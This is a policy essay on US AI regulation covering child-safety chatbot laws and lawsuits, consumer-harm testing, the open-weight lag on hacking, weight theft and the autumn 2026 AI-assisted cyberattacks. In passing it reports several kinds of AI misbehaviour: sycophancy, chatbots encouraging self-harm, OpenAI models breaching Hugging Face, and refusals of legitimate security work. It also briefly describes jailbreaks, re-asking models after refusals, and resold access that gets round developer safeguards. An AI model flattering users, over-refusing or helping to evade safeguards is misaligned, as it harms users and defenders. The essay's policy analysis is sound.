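New York's companion chatbot law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for suicidal users and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human. The attorney general enforces it, whereas California relies on private suits. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared it would in effect ban minors from using companion chatbots.

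Companies may challenge these laws in court. In November 2026, Google, Meta and TikTok sued to block a California law meant to protect minors from social media addiction, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026). A chatbot company could also argue that SB 243's notices are forced speech, but that argument seems weak when the notice only says that a chatbot is not a person.

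The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC enforces this requirement. An older federal law requires online services for children to get parental consent before collecting data from a child under 13.

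Two Senate bills from autumn 2025 would go further. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems and settle whether a chatbot counts as a product. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump asked his advisers to exempt child safety laws from their proposal for federal preemption, so state rules for minors are politically safer than those for frontier models.

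### The lawsuits and their results

By 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to Moen, who reviewed court records and the websites of attorneys general. Most cases had not got far enough for a judge or jury to decide what happened.

| Case | Main allegation | Stage or outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | The Character.AI app caused a 14-year-old's death | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss; settled, then dismissed in October 2026 | Moen |
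| *A.F. v. Character Technologies* | A defective app harmed minors in Texas | Dismissed in October 2026 at the parties' joint request, with no ruling on the merits | Moen |
| Florida v. OpenAI | OpenAI misled users about ChatGPT's safety | Filed in June 2026; the state asked for a temporary injunction in September | Walker |

Character Technologies reached a global settlement with many families, so no court gave a final answer to the free speech question in *Garcia*. The company then filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, quotes it blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and reports that it wants to sell itself under court supervision. The lawsuits may therefore have helped end the company, although it also had trouble making money. One disadvantage of relying on liability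 after the harm is that a bankruptcy can leave later victims with little to collect.

OpenAI is now the main target. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against it that share lawyers and long passages of text. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the main charge as OpenAI making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of making ChatGPT flattering and humanlike so that people would depend on it. A proposed class action over children's data and four private suits were filed in the same week.

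OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. It also wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states' allegations may all concern incidents before that release, but Common Sense Media found in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. An improvement in August would not excuse earlier deception, though it could weaken the case for a broad order against the current product.

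The states have reason to expect a settlement. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add protections for children to end a trial over social media addiction and settle claims by nearly every state. But that case took years, and chatbots could change completely before a similar one ended.

OpenAI is also defending a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A ruling on the duty to warn could affect other cases. If developers have such a duty when a user seems to be planning violence, they would have to monitor private conversations more closely and decide which threats are serious enough to report.

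Several suits also apply consumer law to rogue models. Iowa's includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and a public interest law group sued in September, calling the Hugging Face attack the result of an unfair business practice. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports the broadest request, in which Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. Granting the first part would use a state consumer law to limit the building of models, which neither the June order nor California's frontier law does. The judge would need strong evidence that unreleased models could harm Floridians, and an order limited to minors would be much easier to justify.

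## Whether the same standards should cover consumer harms

Federal reviewers test whether AI models can help with hacking and weapons, but not whether they give bad medical advice or harm teenagers. Consumer groups want governments to do more about these everyday harms, and many state officials want companies to test for them before release. Opponents fear that this would overload the few people who can test for catastrophic risks, or give officials a way to control what chatbots say.

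### Four ways to extend the standards

A government could require developers to test for consumer harms before release, report incidents afterward, or undergo outside audits. It could also block a release because of these harms. These measures impose very different burdens, so someone can reasonably support one and reject another.

The most detailed proposal is a letter that 42 state and territorial attorneys general (2025) sent to 13 AI companies in December 2025. It concerns "sycophantic" outputs, which flatter or agree with users in ways that can hurt them, and "delusional" outputs, which are false or likely to mislead.

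The letter asks companies to test their models for such outputs before release and to publish the results. A tester could, for example, pretend to believe his mother is poisoning him and count how often the model agrees. Such tests are much cheaper than a laboratory trial with novices, but they will miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each year, a company would have to monitor about three million users for a year to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

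Incident reporting can catch problems that the tests miss. The letter asks companies to keep a public log of incidents and fixes, and to tell users who may have received a harmful answer. This would probably be the easiest extension because companies already receive complaints. The main difficulty is deciding what to count. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and existing definitions do not answer this.

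The attorneys general want independent auditors whose work state and federal regulators can check. They also want outside researchers to be able to test models before release and publish without the company's approval, a stronger right than OpenAI gives its embedded assessors.

The letter asks companies to recall products whose dangerous outputs they cannot stop, but it does not ask for a government power to block releases. Blocking a general-purpose model over consumer harms would have the greatest downside of any option, because it would keep the model from everyone who benefits from it, often over a problem that a better filter or age check could fix. Blocking a single product, such as a companion app for children with no working safeguards, would be easier to justify.

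Joint letters like this have no legal force, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* points out, but they can be a step toward a lawsuit. Five of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 had signed this letter.

### The case for extension

Consumer advocates focus on the harm AI is already doing to people. Consumer Federation of America's *Kitchen Table AI Policy* calls for a focus on "the very real damage AI companies are doing today", and Public Citizen's *Confronting the dangers of artificial intelligence* calls for broad regulation before businesses spread AI widely. Even some supporters of weapons testing partly accept this contrast between present and possible future harms. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues for mandatory vetting against catastrophic harm but calls the catastrophes "still theoretical",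 although AI's hacking skills are real.

A government should not wait for a pandemic before testing whether AI models can help cause one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) therefore recommends basing policy on predictions, simulations and historical experience as well as observed harms. This is a good reason to keep the weapons tests, but it does not explain why the standards should exclude consumer harms.

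Users also cannot inspect a model themselves. A parent cannot know how a companion app will respond to a suicidal child, and its response may change when the company updates the model. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, says in *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* that companies have a responsibility "to ensure products are safe before going to market". Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute makes a related complaint that the public cannot scrutinise the benchmarks used in the federal security review. These are strong reasons to publish test results, but an independent laboratory could run the tests as well as a government one.

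Government evaluators already have access to the models. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that every major American frontier developer takes part in voluntary testing by CAISI. While CAISI's predecessor was drafting guidance on misuse in 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) urged it to take a broader view of harm. The draft covered AI-made sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, but left out bias, discrimination and false answers. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024) also asked for guidance on risks other than misuse.

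CAISI has not moved toward covering consumer harms. The government has renamed it to match Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* limits its focus to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Consumer harms are left out because CAISI's tests are meant to protect national security, not because those harms are harder to demonstrate. It is easier to demonstrate that a chatbot gives bad medical advice than that it would help a terrorist build a weapon.

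The last argument against a narrow focus is that it lets the government look active while ignoring most injured people. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026) objects that the proposed federal law would often stop states from protecting residents against harms "they are actually experiencing". Supporters of a narrow law can reply that testing for weapons does not prevent the FTC or the states from protecting consumers. That is true only if the law leaves their powers alone, so its effect on state law may matter more to consumers than its list of tests. The Center for American Progress, which wants new rules for frontier models, also warns that those rules alone will not cure public distrust of AI.

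### The case against, and the replies

CAISI has too little money for the work it already does. The think tank IFP estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year for the tasks related to AI readiness in Trump's 2025 plan, but its budget is about $15 million, or 18% of that. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Britain's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Adding consumer harms such as chatbot flattery to CAISI's work would take evaluators' time away from malware.

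This objection applies only if government staff run the tests. The attorneys general want the companies to run them and independent auditors to check the work. The two kinds of testing also need different people, since a virologist has no special skill at judging a conversation with a depressed teenager. Congress has not yet properly funded either kind, but it could pay for both without taking experts away from weapons testing.

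A second objection is that many consumer harms depend more on the product than on the model. Stanford HAI argued that developers are not best placed to reduce every risk, and wanted guidance for companies that build on their models. Suppose Pip, the invented companion app whose managers turned off its crisis filter, runs on another company's model. Testing that model before release would not reveal the managers' decision. The medical study by Bean and colleagues showed the same limit of testing a model by itself.

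But some harms begin in the model. The attorneys general point to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers that get high ratings. People often like to hear that they are right, so the model can learn to agree with them even when they are wrong. Every app built on the model may then have the same flaw. It makes sense to test the model for flattery and the app for safeguards such as age checks and crisis referrals.

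Political control is a more serious danger. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed CAISI's predecessor in 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). On the other side of politics, the Center for American Progress cites Trump's order against "woke AI" as a reason to fear secret demands about what models say. CAISI is not well protected from such pressure. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

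Consumer tests would give officials more opportunity for this kind of abuse than hacking tests do. Testers can check whether an exploit works regardless of their politics. But the attorneys general define a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead, so officials who could block a model for such outputs would have to decide what is true about vaccines, elections or crime. The First Amendment would limit what they could do, but a company in a hurry to launch might give in before a court ruled.

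Governments could avoid most of this danger by testing only narrow kinds of conduct. Testers can check whether a chatbot gives a suicidal user the number of a crisis line, or talks to a child about sex, regardless of their politics. Courts could keep handling false statements under ordinary consumer law.

Finally, existing laws already allow many victims to seek compensation. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general told Congress that states had passed targeted laws on problems such as AI scams, deepfakes and harmful chatbots (NAAG (2025), their national association, published a summary). They were opposing a federal ban on state AI laws, not pre-release testing. The states, territories and District of Columbia have 56 attorneys general between them, so at least

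36 + 42 − 56 = 22

signed both letters. They evidently did not think that their existing laws made safety tests unnecessary.

Unlike testing, liability can cover harms that no tester foresaw, but it is slow, as the unresolved chatbot lawsuits show. Consumer Reports' *CR Publishes Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations* recommends clearer liability and more money for the FTC and state regulators. Consumer Federation of America (2026) supports the People-First Chatbot Act, which would let people sue over harmful outcomes. Neither proposal depends on government testing of models before release.

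### Equal expected harm, different tools

The choice of tool also depends on how a harm is distributed, as two hypothetical risks illustrate. In the first, there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone uses an AI model to kill a million people. In the second, each of a chatbot's billion users has a one-in-a-million chance each year of dying because of it.

| | Catastrophe | Everyday harm |
|---|---|---|
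| Expected deaths per year | 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 | 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000 |
| Deaths in a typical year | None | About 940 to 1,060 |
| Chance of ten years without a death | 99% | Practically zero |

Halving either risk would save an expected 500 lives a year, so a government that cares about expected deaths should be willing to pay as much for one as for the other. The example is therefore no reason to neglect consumers.

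But the government has to learn about catastrophic risks differently from consumer harms. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99.0% if the annual risk were 0.1%, and 99.9% if it were 0.01%. Officials could therefore learn almost nothing from a quiet decade about which figure was right, and the first catastrophe would come too late to be a useful lesson. For these risks, they have to rely on evidence such as uplift trials and hacking tests, and act on it before release.

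The company can make changes to the chatbot and see whether they work. If a better filter cuts deaths from 1,000 a year to 800, chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large. The company can then try another improvement.

Counting these deaths would still take work. At the world's average death rate, about eight million of the billion users would die each year from all causes, and that number can vary by several thousand through chance alone, so nobody could detect the extra 1,000 deaths in the total. Investigators would have to collect reports and work out which deaths the chatbot had contributed to. Everyday harms can therefore be corrected only if someone builds a system for reporting them.

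Lawsuits also work better against the everyday risk. At $1 million per death, the chatbot's developer would owe about $1 billion a year, which a large company could pay and would want to avoid. A catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, which is more than most companies are worth. A developer that would go bankrupt before paying the full amount has too little financial reason to prevent the catastrophe.

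A consumer advocate could fairly object that the 0.1% is a guess. If the true figure is 0.01%, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, and if it is 1%, the toll is 10,000. Governments should try to improve the estimate, but they can't wait until it is as reliable as a count of actual deaths.

### How medicines, cars and aircraft are regulated

A government can regulate dangerous products with both checks before sale and reports afterwards. The United States uses both for medicines, cars and aircraft, though the balance differs for each.

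| Product | Before sale | After sale |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The FDA reviews clinical trials and decides whether to approve the drug | Makers report serious side effects, and the FDA can add warnings or withdraw approval |
| Cars | Makers certify for themselves that they meet federal standards | Regulators collect reports of defects and can order recalls |
| Aircraft | The Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design | Independent investigators study accidents, crews report near misses confidentially, and regulators can ground aircraft |

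Sexton lists cars, medicines and nuclear technology as products the country vets before they reach the public. Cars fit that description least well, because American carmakers do not need official approval for each new model. Regulators instead rely heavily on recalls, which the attorneys general also want AI companies to use.

Even strict approval misses many harms that emerge only in later reports. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of seeing no deaths from it. Approval also takes time. Sexton accepts that the FDA can take years, while developers release frontier models every few months.

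*Certified Safe* (2024) nevertheless argues that governments should seriously consider approval for frontier AI, and notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. The FDA assesses each device for a stated medical use. This approach addresses consumer harms better than approving a general-purpose model would, because an evaluator can test whether a program reads X-rays safely but not whether ChatGPT is safe for everything people might ask it.

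The comparison with products is weaker for weapons and hacking. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that "powerful AI systems are not ordinary products", because a company can misuse a model internally or a thief can steal its weights. By contrast, a drug cannot poison anyone while it stays in a warehouse. Approval at release may therefore come too late for some of the AI dangers that governments worry about most. On timing alone, it suits consumer harms better, since nearly all of them happen after release.

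Aviation offers the most useful lessons about reporting. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis to improve the EU's AI incident reports by copying two aviation principles. Reports would be separate from legal liability, and an independent authority would investigate them. A pilot is more likely to admit a mistake if the report cannot be used against her. AI companies might be more open under the same protection, but a family whose child has died needs evidence to sue. A law could resolve this conflict by keeping the company's report out of court while leaving the chat logs available to the family.

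### Shared reporting with separate tests

One middle position is to collect all serious AI incidents in one system but keep the release tests separate. Government experts would continue to test models for help with weapons and hacking. Companies would test their own products for consumer harms, and auditors would check the results.

Shared reporting makes sense because one weakness can cause both kinds of harm. A jailbreak that defeats a chatbot's self-harm filter might also defeat its biology filter, and teenagers may find it long before a terrorist does. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that every serious incident may follow from less serious ones. Sidhu and colleagues found that AI has no widely used system for recording near misses, though other dangerous industries do. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated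 monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Complaints from ordinary users could therefore help security staff.

A shared system could easily fill up with trivial complaints, so officials would need to sort reports by severity and send each one to the right agency. They would also have to interpret the totals carefully. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched an incident database for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They counted two such harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The 2025 entries included a few reports that each covered many people, one of them based on a statement from OpenAI about its users, so the increase does not mean that chatbots became thousands of times more dangerous in a year.

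Mengesha and colleagues propose measuring use as well as harm. Suppose harmful conversations double from 100 to 200 while all conversations about suicide quadruple. More people are getting hurt, but the share of those conversations that are harmful has halved, so the safeguards may be improving. If harm grew faster than use, officials would have reason to act quickly. This approach would work well only if companies disclosed much more about how people use their products.

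Another possibility is to have private auditors examine both kinds of risk. Two proposals in Congress would have the government license "independent verification organizations" to check AI companies' safety practices. Sexton sees these organizations as one way to vet models for catastrophic harm, and Congress could have them check for consumer harms too. This would ease the burden on CAISI, but Sexton warns that auditors paid by the companies they audit could become rubber stamps.

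The EU comes closest to combining shared reporting with separate tests. Developers of the largest models must assess risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, while companies that sell AI for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring or medical devices, have separate duties. Both must report serious incidents, whether the harm came from a cyberattack or from bad advice.

However, Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports about high-risk uses go to national authorities while reports about the largest models go to the EU's AI Office, and nobody has to combine or publish them. So a French regulator and the AI Office could each hold part of the evidence of the same fault.

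Companion apps can also fall between the two sets of rules. If Pip were sold in Europe, it would probably not count as a high-risk use, so its maker would not have to report a user's suicide under these rules. The developer of the underlying model might have to report it, but only if it heard about the death and the model contributed to it. The EU therefore has separate tests but only partly shared reporting. It could close much of the gap by requiring app makers to report deaths and serious injuries to the AI Office, and by letting the AI Office and national authorities read each other's reports.

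## How to tell whether the limits work

A limit on AI models works if attackers do less harm than they would without it and the burden on legitimate users is reasonable. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the limit, so governments must rely on indirect signs. AI-assisted attacks rose in autumn 2026, but the attackers often used cheap open-weight models, which the American review does not cover.

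### What to measure

| Goal | Measure | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer capable attackers | Number of groups carrying out attacks that need the restricted skill | One group with AI can look like several, and the best attackers may escape notice |
| Time for defenders | Share of serious flaws that users have fixed before attackers get a comparable model | Counting flaws found or fixes published, instead of fixes installed |
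| Faster detection | Median time from break-in to discovery | The median leaves out break-ins that nobody discovers |
| Acceptable cost | Honest requests refused, weeks of delay, customers lost | Companies may delay launches, and customers may leave, for other reasons |

Counting attackers is of little use for biological weapons because attacks are so rare. Officials could instead repeat the uplift trials with tools attackers can get, such as a public model with its safeguards on and the best open-weight model. If novices do as well with the open-weight model as with a restricted one, the restriction no longer prevents much.

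A developer that hosts its own model can sometimes detect an attack before the victim does, because it can see an account's requests. It could measure how long it takes to suspend an account after the first malicious request. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computers.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by about six or seven months, according to the most recent estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The leading open-weight model at the time was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

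In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, the earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind in hacking and six months behind in overall ability.

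It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by July, according to AISI's tests. The October estimate is at the top of AISI's range, but it comes from different tests.

How far open models seem to lag depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap across 17 benchmarks of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare a model for a test they have seen. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a public test of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Someone who looked only at that score would think there was no gap.

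AISI may have slightly overstated how far open-weight models lag, because it did not try hard to get the best performance out of them. But all these comparisons leave out models that companies keep for internal use, so open-weight models are probably further behind the strongest model in existence than the comparisons suggest.

An average gap may also be of little use in predicting how open-weight models will follow a sudden jump. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether they would match the large improvements of April 2026. If the gap stays the same, people could download a model around the middle of 2027 that can solve Zero Energy, the range GPT-6.2 Astra completed.

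### What the delay is worth

A delay helps only if defenders use it. Suppose a restricted model lets them find 1,000 serious flaws at once, and each month users install fixes for a fixed share of the flaws that remain. When attackers get a comparable model, the number of flaws left is

1,000 × (1 − monthly share)^months.

| Share fixed each month | Flaws left after 4 months | Flaws left after 7 months |
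|---|---|---|
| 5% | 815 | 698 |
| 20% | 410 | 210 |
| 50% | 63 | 8 |

At the slowest repair rate, three extra months remove fewer than 120 flaws. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% removes about 405 more within the first four months. A government may therefore gain more by helping people install fixes than by extending the delay. Slow repairs were already the bottleneck in Project Glasswing.

Security fixes can also help attackers. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can compare the versions before and after a fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases before users had received the update. It produced working attacks for roughly $1,000 each that needed only one click from the victim. On 1 December, Britain's NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours,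 according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

A government review can use up some of the delay. Suppose open-weight developers need six months to catch up through their own research, and officials keep the new model from defenders for the first 30 days. Defenders then have about five months, and at the 20% rate, 328 flaws would remain instead of 262. Officials could avoid this loss by letting a few defenders use the model during the review.

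The loss would also be smaller if the developers catching up relied on distillation, because they could not copy a model's answers until its release. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that distillation is not the main reason Chinese laboratories keep up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at writing exploits. Both could be right, since copied answers might pass on common skills better than rare ones.

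### Other ways around the limits

Foreign developers can ignore an American review. Axios reported in August that Chinese laboratories were pressing ahead with models tuned for hacking while some American laboratories slowed their releases. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, but it also planned to publish the weights within weeks. By October, Epoch AI was treating GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model.

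Attackers can also buy access to closed models from resellers, who open accounts, perhaps with false identities, and sell access to people the developer would refuse. According to Martin, the NCSC mentioned "illegal API resellers" as one source of the models behind recent attacks but gave no figures. An ordinary resold account still has the public model's safeguards, so a stolen or resold account from a trusted-access programme would be much more dangerous.

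Officials could track the price of resold access to restricted models. A price far above the official one probably means developers are making access scarce, while a similar price means the account checks are not stopping many buyers. The price could be misleading, however, because sellers may be passing off cheaper models as restricted ones.

Jailbreaks let people misuse a closed model without a special account. Developers can block a jailbreak once they find it, so it is useful to measure how long skilled testers take to find one that works on many dangerous tasks, and how long the developer takes to fix it. Retesting only old jailbreaks would make the safeguards look better than they are. With open-weight models, attackers may not need a jailbreak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again.

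### Protecting model weights from theft

Theft is potentially the worst of these failures because someone who steals a new model's weights gets the strongest available version without the delay. A low number of reported thefts would not be very reassuring, since a careful thief can copy the weights without the company ever noticing.

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the security of frontier AI laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. The economic case for this is strong, because a company pays the full cost of better security, but much of the harm falls on other people if a foreign government steals its model. Companies will therefore tend to spend too little on security.

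In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump told the Defense and Energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to work with companies on securing data centres and advanced AI technology. The Congressional Research Service says this could include information sharing, joint testing and research, and technical support. None of these measures sets a minimum level of security that companies must meet.

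A binding standard could limit how many employees can copy the weights, require a second person's approval, and have government hackers test the defences. It could also cap how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes. At 100 megabytes per second, a thief would need

10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 10⁴ seconds,

or under three hours. With a cap of one megabyte per second, the theft would take more than eleven days, which gives staff much longer to notice. A page of text takes only a few kilobytes, so the capped servers could still send out hundreds of pages of answers every second. The cap would not stop an employee who could walk out with a disk, so the company would need physical security as well.

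Strict security slows engineers' work on a model by making it harder to access. That may be acceptable for a model that can break into well-defended networks, but excessive for one that is no better than what people can already download. Arnold and Llerena propose making companies report every theft, which would be much less of a burden and would let officials learn when a delay they were counting on had ended.

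### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the NCSC warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. It said the attackers combined cheap open-weight models, or illegally resold access to models, with software that lets a model run hacking tools by itself. Security teams had developed that software to test their own defences. But the NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, that the attacks were noisy and so easy to detect, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

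Three weeks earlier, Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had still seen no rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true, because attackers could be trying more old weaknesses without making much use of the new ones. Defenders were busy, with the Linux kernel project alone having fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a month.

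Officials were most worried about ARTEX, an open-source program released in July. The FBI warned that people with minimal technical skill could use it to run complex attacks on several targets at once (JC Post, *FBI warning*, 2026). In some cases, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people.

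ARTEX's developer withdrew it in October, but other people kept sharing copies. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and November, and 7,596 of them (90%) first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and security teams, so this is not a count of attackers. It does show that a developer can do little once people have their own copies.

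On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement around the world since at least October. It named no victims or culprits, as Skinner reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). People were still choosing the targets and supervising the attacks. The warning is good evidence that the problem is widespread, but it doesn't show how fast attacks are growing because it gave no number of incidents.

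The FBI also published 102 internet addresses linked to the attacks and urged organisations to contain intrusions automatically (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). A security team that reads its alerts the next morning will be too late to stop an attacker who needs only three hours, even if it detects every attack.

Japan's privacy regulator received fewer than 200 breach reports a month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September. Daily reports therefore rose roughly fivefold, from about 10 in September (303 ÷ 30) to about 52 in October (830 ÷ 16).

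Attacks probably did not rise by that much, because many companies may report the same break-in if they all use the cloud service that was attacked. Jiji Press' *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a private survey that counted 237 breaches in November, 52 of them at providers of cloud services. In one of these, an attack on Plaid led to breaches at about 2,200 other companies, so the regulator could in principle receive that many reports about a single attack. The regulator's figures also leave out finance and telecommunications firms, and do not show how many attackers used AI.

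### Why more attacks do not prove that the limits failed

Suppose that attacks rise from 100 a month to 300 after a government restricts a model, but would have risen to 500 without the restriction. Although the total has tripled, the restriction has prevented 200 attacks a month, but nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened without it.

The autumn attacks mostly relied on abilities that the limits were never meant to remove. A criminal with an open-weight model and a list of badly protected systems does not need Mythos 5. The American review could hardly have stopped them, because it covers only closed frontier models. Critics can fairly call the review too narrow, but that is a separate question from whether it keeps the strongest abilities away from attackers.

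The best available comparison is between attacks that may require a restricted model, such as finding new flaws in well-defended systems, and attacks that do not, such as trying known weaknesses. If the limits work, the harder attacks should become common months after the easier ones, at about the time open-weight models catch up with restricted models. The NCSC's finding that attackers used no new weaknesses fits this pattern. But it is only weak evidence that the limits worked, because attackers may not have wanted the best models if easy targets were profitable enough.

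Investigators would have much better evidence that the limits had failed if they traced a series of sophisticated attacks to a stolen or resold copy of a restricted model. Finding such cases would require victims to share technical records and developers to check whether the attackers had used their models.

Better reporting could also raise the number of recorded attacks. Companies look harder for intrusions after a public warning, and they find noisy attacks more easily than quiet ones. The number of newly disclosed software flaws is also hard to interpret. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a surge in critical disclosures that people called "Black October". He takes it as a sign that AI's risks were starting to materialise, but he also thinks the strain on emergency responders looks like the system working. More disclosures can mean that defenders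 are fixing software faster, but they also give attackers more flaws to exploit until users install the fixes.

### What the limits have cost

The clearest drawback so far is delay. The broad launch of GPT-5.6 was held up for about two weeks, and Fable 5 was offline for almost three. These delays are short compared with a six-month lead, but they would add up if every new model went through the same process. The government isn't responsible for all of the slowdown, since some companies have also held models back because of their own security concerns.

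The harm to defenders from the June shutdown and from refusals of legitimate work is harder to estimate. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This shows that a model nobody can withdraw or monitor can be useful for defense. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

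Governments could partly measure how much the limits hinder legitimate security work by giving the public version of each model a fixed set of legitimate security tasks and counting the refusals. They should also record how long honest applicants wait for trusted access, and how many give up. A low refusal rate among existing customers could be misleading, because the people the safeguards hindered most may already have left.

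There is less evidence that limits are driving customers to foreign models. In *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), Stratfor warned in June that the limits could hand Chinese companies a victory, but this was a forecast. Customers also have other reasons to switch, such as price. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Customers can also run open-weight models privately, and after the June shutdown a business might value a model that no government can suddenly switch off.

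A fair test would compare customers the limits affect heavily, such as security firms and virologists, with similar customers they barely affect. If both groups moved to Chinese models at the same rate, price would be the more likely explanation. If security firms moved much faster, especially after a shutdown or a rise in refusals, the limits would probably explain the difference.
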